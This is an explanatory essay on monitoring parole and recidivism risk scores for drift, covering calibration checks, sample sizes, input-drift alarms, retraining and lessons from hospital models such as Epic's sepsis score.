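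An agency should check ranking and predicted rates separately for each release year. In Illinois, a test of ranking alone would have missed the out-of-date rates. The agency can measure ranking with the AUC and check the rates with the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of failures divided by the number the score predicted. A ratio of 1 means the predicted total was exactly right. The old Illinois rates would have given a ratio of about 0.66 for men paroled from 1936 through 1944, meaning about a third fewer failures than predicted.

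The agency then has to repeat both checks for men, women and each racial group. PATTERN, for example, ranked Black women accurately by risk but overestimated that risk.

Full outcomes take years, so the agency also needs an early estimate. Ohlin's method of projecting final rates from first-year violations came within about two points on average. But the timing of failures can change, so once the full outcomes for a release year are known, the agency should compare them with the estimate and publish the difference. Medical AI has a similar problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports as substitutes for confirmed outcomes, and warns that these substitutes may be wrong.

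For each person, the agency should store the answer to every item, the version of the score, the cut-offs in force, the computer's result, and any override with the reason for it. The Bureau of Prisons kept only PATTERN's final categories, which made scoring mistakes hard to trace. The agency should also record who was refused release and how closely officers supervised those released, because these decisions affect which failures are detected.

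The definition of failure belongs in the log too, preferably as a computer program. The labeling program in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* counts a release as a failure if the person committed a crime within five years that sent them back to prison. An agency with a program like this can apply a new definition to old releases and see how much of a change in the failure rate comes from the new definition.

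Finally, people who did not build the score should repeat the tests using its data and code, which is how consultants found PATTERN's wrong weights. These outsiders should also rescore a sample of real cases to catch staff scoring mistakes.

### Deciding in advance when to act

An agency is more likely to correct errors like PATTERN's if it commits to rules before seeing the results. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends doing so for credit scores, partly because it leaves less room to explain away a bad result.

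The rules might look like this:

| What the yearly test finds | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Failures are at least 20% above or below the prediction, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Recalibrates the rates |
| For two years running, one group's failure rate differs by five points or more from that of others with the same scores | Rebuilds the score |
| The score ranks people no better than age and past convictions do | Withdraws the score |
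| An error is still there a year after the agency should have corrected it | Suspends the score until somebody fixes it |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. The 20% comes from *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction*, which proposes checking a heart attack score at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and retraining it only if there is evidence of a wider change. The 20% rule would have flagged the out-of-date Illinois rates and both Chicago models. The five-point rule would have flagged PATTERN's errors for Black women and Native American men, and the one-year limit would have required a decision about them by the end of 2022.

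Before rebuilding a score, the agency can try shifting all the score's predicted rates to fit the new outcomes. The credit-risk protocol does this to check whether a change in the base rate could explain the error. If the shift removes the error, recalibration is probably enough.

### How many outcomes does it take to see an error?

A hundred completed cases are enough to notice a 15-point error in a predicted failure rate. Suppose a score predicts that 44% of the people in one band will fail, which was the average violation rate in Illinois from 1925 through 1935. Even if the prediction is right, the observed rate among 100 people will typically differ from 44% by about 5 percentage points, the standard error, which is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100). If only 29 of the 100 fail, the gap is 15 points, or about three standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 tries.

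Detecting smaller errors takes far more people, because halving the standard error requires four times as many cases. A gap of two standard errors is the usual minimum for ruling out chance, and a 2-point gap reaches it only with about 2,500 people. Even with that many, the agency would miss a real 2-point error about half the time, because the observed gap would fall below 2 points about as often as above it.

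The agency also has to wait for the outcomes. The table assumes a three-year follow-up and counts from the first release.

| Error in the 44% rate | People needed to reach two standard errors | Wait if 500 people in the band leave each year | Wait if 50 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 44 | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 points | 99 | 3.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 points | 394 | 3.8 years | 10.9 years |
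| 2 points | 2,464 | 7.9 years | 52 years |

The last column could describe women or a small racial group. No agency can detect a 2-point error in a group that size, and detecting a 5-point error would take so long that the rate might have changed again. Errors in predicting rare outcomes are hard to detect for the same reason. If the predicted rate is 8%, a 20% relative error is only 1.6 points, and it takes about 1,150 people for that error to reach two standard errors.

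Large errors, however, show up quickly once outcomes are known. Ohlin's later sample included almost 900 men a year, so once the men released over about six weeks had finished parole, their outcomes would have been enough to reveal the 15-point fall in the overall rate. Yet Illinois seems to have used its 1938 table for about twelve years.

Early outcomes can shorten the wait. If half of all failures come in the first year, the score's predicted first-year rate is 22%, and a true final rate of 29% corresponds to a first-year rate of 14.5%. The gap is only 7.5 points, so it takes about 275 people instead of 100 for it to reach three standard errors. But with 500 releases a year, the agency would have an answer in about a year and a half instead of more than three years.

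Repeated testing also produces false alarms. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) simulated applying a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as patients accumulated. The test raised at least one false alarm 21% of the time. Ten yearly tests at the same 5% level, each on different people, would have a 40% chance of at least one. In the simulation, using a 0.5% level for each test cut the 21% to 3%. The stricter level makes real gaps harder to detect, because a gap must reach about 2.8 standard errors instead of two.

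Statisticians have also designed tests that can run indefinitely without accumulating false alarms. One, in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), detected 96% of cases in which a weak drift gradually spread, but took an average of 1,919 observations. At 500 outcomes a year, that would take nearly four years, in addition to the follow-up period.

### How quickly do newer models go out of date?

Some models decay much faster than any parole table did. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports on a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In 52 weeks, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining the classifier every quarter kept its AUC much steadier.

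Health scores look more like the parole record. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) tests a score built from a 2015 survey of American high school students and left unchanged through four later surveys. The score uses 14 answers, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and alcohol, to estimate whether a student had attempted suicide in the past year. Its AUC was 0.859 in 2015 and stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 through 2023. The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.83 in 2017, 0.92 in 2019, 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023, so the score overestimated risk in three of the four later surveys.

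A model for severe tooth loss showed the same pattern. According to *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, its AUC fell from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024, while its ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so by 2024 it was predicting about 27% more cases than the survey found. Both scores estimate something that has already happened when the person answers the survey, so checking them doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

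Intensive care records from 2010 to 2020 may help explain why risk scores can keep ranking people well for years. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 links between patients' characteristics and death changed significantly, after adjustment for other factors. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked later ones well by risk, although it predicted too many deaths. The changes in the links had partly canceled each other out. The same may have happened in parole scores, which add up many items.

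A model's ability to rank people by risk doesn't always last, though. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared hospital models of different ages. After eight years, a model's AUC was about 5% to more than 17% lower than a newly trained model's, depending on the method. The method that lost the least was also consistently inaccurate, so a stable AUC doesn't prove that a model is good.

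### Do alarms on the inputs predict a loss of accuracy?

Because outcomes are slow to arrive, many organizations monitor a model's inputs instead. Software compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts an input's values into ten bins and adds up how much the share in each bin has changed. By convention, a PSI above 0.2 sets off an alarm.

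In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested an alarm based on the population stability index (PSI) on census income data. Each day's records were drawn at random from the same data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 100 records it went off on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Small samples set it off because 50 records spread over ten bins leave about five in each, and chance alone can easily double or halve that number. A single prison might well score fewer than 200 people in a month.

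Other alarms were quieter, but one of the quietest also missed nearly all the changes that Singh deliberately introduced.

An alarm can also correctly detect a change in the inputs when accuracy has not fallen. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 existing alarms on 14 datasets in which the data had changed, using a recent type of prediction model that learns a new task from a table of examples without further training. On one dataset, accuracy had improved by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 methods still raised an alarm every time. Their own method did better overall, but it almost always raised false alarms on two other datasets, including one on the readmission of diabetic patients. They also prove that no alarm of this kind can respond only to harmful changes.

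In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found a similar result with payment-fraud data. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 inputs shifted significantly, but the model did not consistently lose accuracy. By contrast, in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave became much less precise within months, and the PSI did not explain the drop.

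For parole, the missed errors are probably the bigger worry. When Illinois parolees with the same scores began to violate less often, nothing in their files needed to change, so an alarm that monitors the inputs could have failed to go off even though almost every predicted rate was wrong. These alarms are more useful for catching clerical problems, such as an item that suddenly goes missing or a jump in the number of prisoners credited with a program.

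### When does updating a model make it worse?

Ma and colleagues also tested ways of repairing their suicide-risk score. One method recalibrated the score, and another re-estimated all the weights. The researchers gave each method the same small sample of new answers and checked the result on other students, repeating this 50 times for each survey.

Re-estimating the weights with 250 new answers was worse than leaving the model unchanged, lowering the AUC by about 0.04. Recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey. The samples were too small for re-estimation because only 19 to 27 of the 250 students had attempted suicide. The next table shows the results with 1,000 new answers. Ma and colleagues had decided beforehand how close the predicted rates had to be to the actual rates to count as well calibrated.

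| Survey | Well calibrated after recalibration | Well calibrated after re-estimating all weights | AUC after recalibration | AUC after re-estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% of repetitions | 22% | 0.859 | 0.847 |
| 2019 | 80% | 54% | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| 2021 | 84% | 68% | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| 2023 | 76% | 70% | 0.858 | 0.844 |

Recalibration with 2,000 answers met the standard in at least 92% of repetitions. The original score was still accurate in 2021, and updating it from small samples mostly added chance errors.

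This agrees with the parole research of the 1970s, in which weights estimated from a few hundred men predicted poorly for other men. The number of failures probably matters more than the number of people. The samples of 1,000 students contained about 100 suicide attempts. To observe 100 failures, a parole agency would need about 230 people if the failure rate were 44%, but 1,250 if it were 8%.

Ma and colleagues found that even a model built on newer data, from the previous survey, was not reliably better than the one from 2015. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) tested several methods designed to keep models accurate on later data, and none was better overall than using the most recent model.

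Alarms that trigger retraining can make a model's predictions worse. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, simulated streams of 1,000 cases with one sudden change near the middle, and reset the model whenever an alarm went off. Resetting helped when the change was severe, but when it was mild, models that kept learning from new cases without resets did as well or better. More false alarms were associated with more prediction errors in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and alarm, and with fewer errors in two. Even correct alarms could increase errors if there were several, because each reset discarded what the model had learned.

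Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining after an alarm in 3,933 simulated runs. For models that did not learn between retrainings, the schedule was more accurate by about 9 to 16 points on artificial data with sudden or gradual changes. Alarms did better only when the data kept switching back and forth. One kind of alarm used up most of its allowed retrainings before anything had changed, and another missed gradual change. These results favor a fixed schedule for parole scores too, but the simulation provided the true outcome right after each prediction, and no parole board can get outcomes that quickly.

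Frequent retraining makes more sense where outcomes arrive quickly. An emergency department learns within hours or days whether it has admitted a child. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was 3.1 points with weekly retraining and 5.2 points with none. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that most sales-forecasting models lost less than 5% of their accuracy without retraining, but their estimates of uncertainty got worse. This is a little like a risk score that still ranks people well after its predicted rates have become inaccurate.

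Retraining can also expose a model to data that its own use has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes research on hospital records in which repeated updates could increase false positives while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on all the past data was safer than updating with only the latest data.

### What happened to hospital models after deployment?

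The closest widely used modern parallel to a parole table may be a score from Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. The score is meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 when outsiders tested it.

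Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its cut-off at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The differences between systems support Ohlin's advice that each state should calculate its own rates.

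Replacing a bad score also took a long time. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, and 95 used the second.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied how regular updating of models affects different groups of patients in veterans' hospitals in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They built three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter through 2023 on about 1.57 million later operations. An automatic check triggered recalibration whenever a model's predicted rates drifted too far from the observed ones. This happened twice for the death model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

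Recalibration corrected the predicted rates overall, but it had mixed effects on the gaps between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white ones, and recalibration improved it for both without closing the gap. For readmission, recalibration returned the gap in accuracy between men and women to about its original size. The original pneumonia model's gap between men and women had narrowed because its predicted rates got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Recalibration fixed the men's rates, and the gap returned. An agency that tracked only the gap might have preferred the worse model, so it should also report the error for each group.

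Davis and colleagues also mention a sepsis model that hospital staff temporarily switched off early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after its alerts had risen by 43%. A hospital can do that within days because staff see alerts immediately and usually have other ways to decide. A prison service may not be able to if the law ties release to a score, so a plan should set out in advance how decisions will be made if the score is suspended.

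Even hospitals seldom monitor this carefully. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual checks as manual and sporadic. The title of an interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, suggests that part of the reason is a lack of clear responsibility for the work. An agency should therefore name the person who will run the tests and the person who will act on the results.

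### Where the comparison with parole tables fails

Illinois used one table for years, so researchers could wait for outcomes and then judge it. An agency that rebuilds its model every quarter and follows people for three years will have used twelve versions before it has full results for the first. It can partly solve this problem by continuing to score new people with the old versions without acting on those scores. The four health systems in the sepsis study kept Epic's first version running in the background after they switched to the second, so Wong and colleagues could compare both on the same patients.

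Burgess also published his table, so anybody could check it. Epic's model is proprietary, and Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with company staff as their source for its internal accuracy figures. An agency can still compare a proprietary model's scores with outcomes, which is enough to find most errors in the predicted rates. But it can't find the cause of an error, and it may not know when the vendor has changed the model. Agencies could deal with some of this by writing contracts that require notice of every change, copies of old versions and permission to publish test results.

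Newer models may also use far more inputs. A clerk could check all 21 of Burgess's items. Catalonia's RisCanvi has 43. The fraud data that Dasari examined had 428 inputs, and testing each of them at the 5% level would raise about 21 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Many inputs also come automatically from other organizations' databases, and a change there can affect the score without anyone in the agency knowing. Hospitals have found that even new laboratory equipment can make a model's predictions fail.

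A language model that read a prisoner's file and estimated the risk would be even harder to monitor. It would have no fixed list of items or weights, and a small change in the instructions could change the scores. It might give the same file different scores on different days. Testing it on old cases would be unreliable, because its training data might include news about what those people did after release. The provider might retire the model before anyone released under it had been followed for three years.

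One partial remedy is for the agency to keep a few hundred old files and have the model score them again every month. If the scores change although the files have not, it knows within weeks that the model has changed. The agency still has to wait for outcomes to learn whether the new scores are better.

### The case against elaborate monitoring

Monitoring may help keep a score in use that should not be used. A parole law like Louisiana's could rely on a perfectly calibrated score and still deny hearings to many people who would not fail. If 44% of the people in some band fail, as predicted, the law would also deny a hearing to the other 56%. Officials could present a yearly report showing that the predicted rate was accurate to a court or legislature as proof that the system works, although the report would not assess whether the rule was fair.

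Merely promising a review can have the same effect. Canadian courts twice dismissed Jeffrey Ewert's case as premature because of such a promise. Critics of PATTERN could also reasonably conclude that publishing an error had become a substitute for fixing it.

But an unmonitored score can stay in use just as long, as New York City's pretrial score and the original Static-99 rates did. Monitoring also produced much of the evidence that critics now use, including the figures on Black women and Native Americans in federal prisons. Stopping the tests would not remove the scores, and it would leave prisoners with less evidence to use in court.

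An agency could reduce the risk by giving every score an end date, after which it lapses unless a legislature or an independent board renews it. Besides accuracy figures, the people deciding on renewal should know how many people the score kept in prison, roughly how many of them would have succeeded if released, and whether a simpler rule would do as well.

The other objection is that a small state may release too few people to detect anything but large errors, and may have no statisticians to spare. Such a state could use a simple points score based on age and criminal record, which would probably rank people nearly as well as a complex model and be much easier to check. If it cannot collect the outcomes, it cannot know whether its predicted rates are right, and it should not use them to decide who stays in prison.
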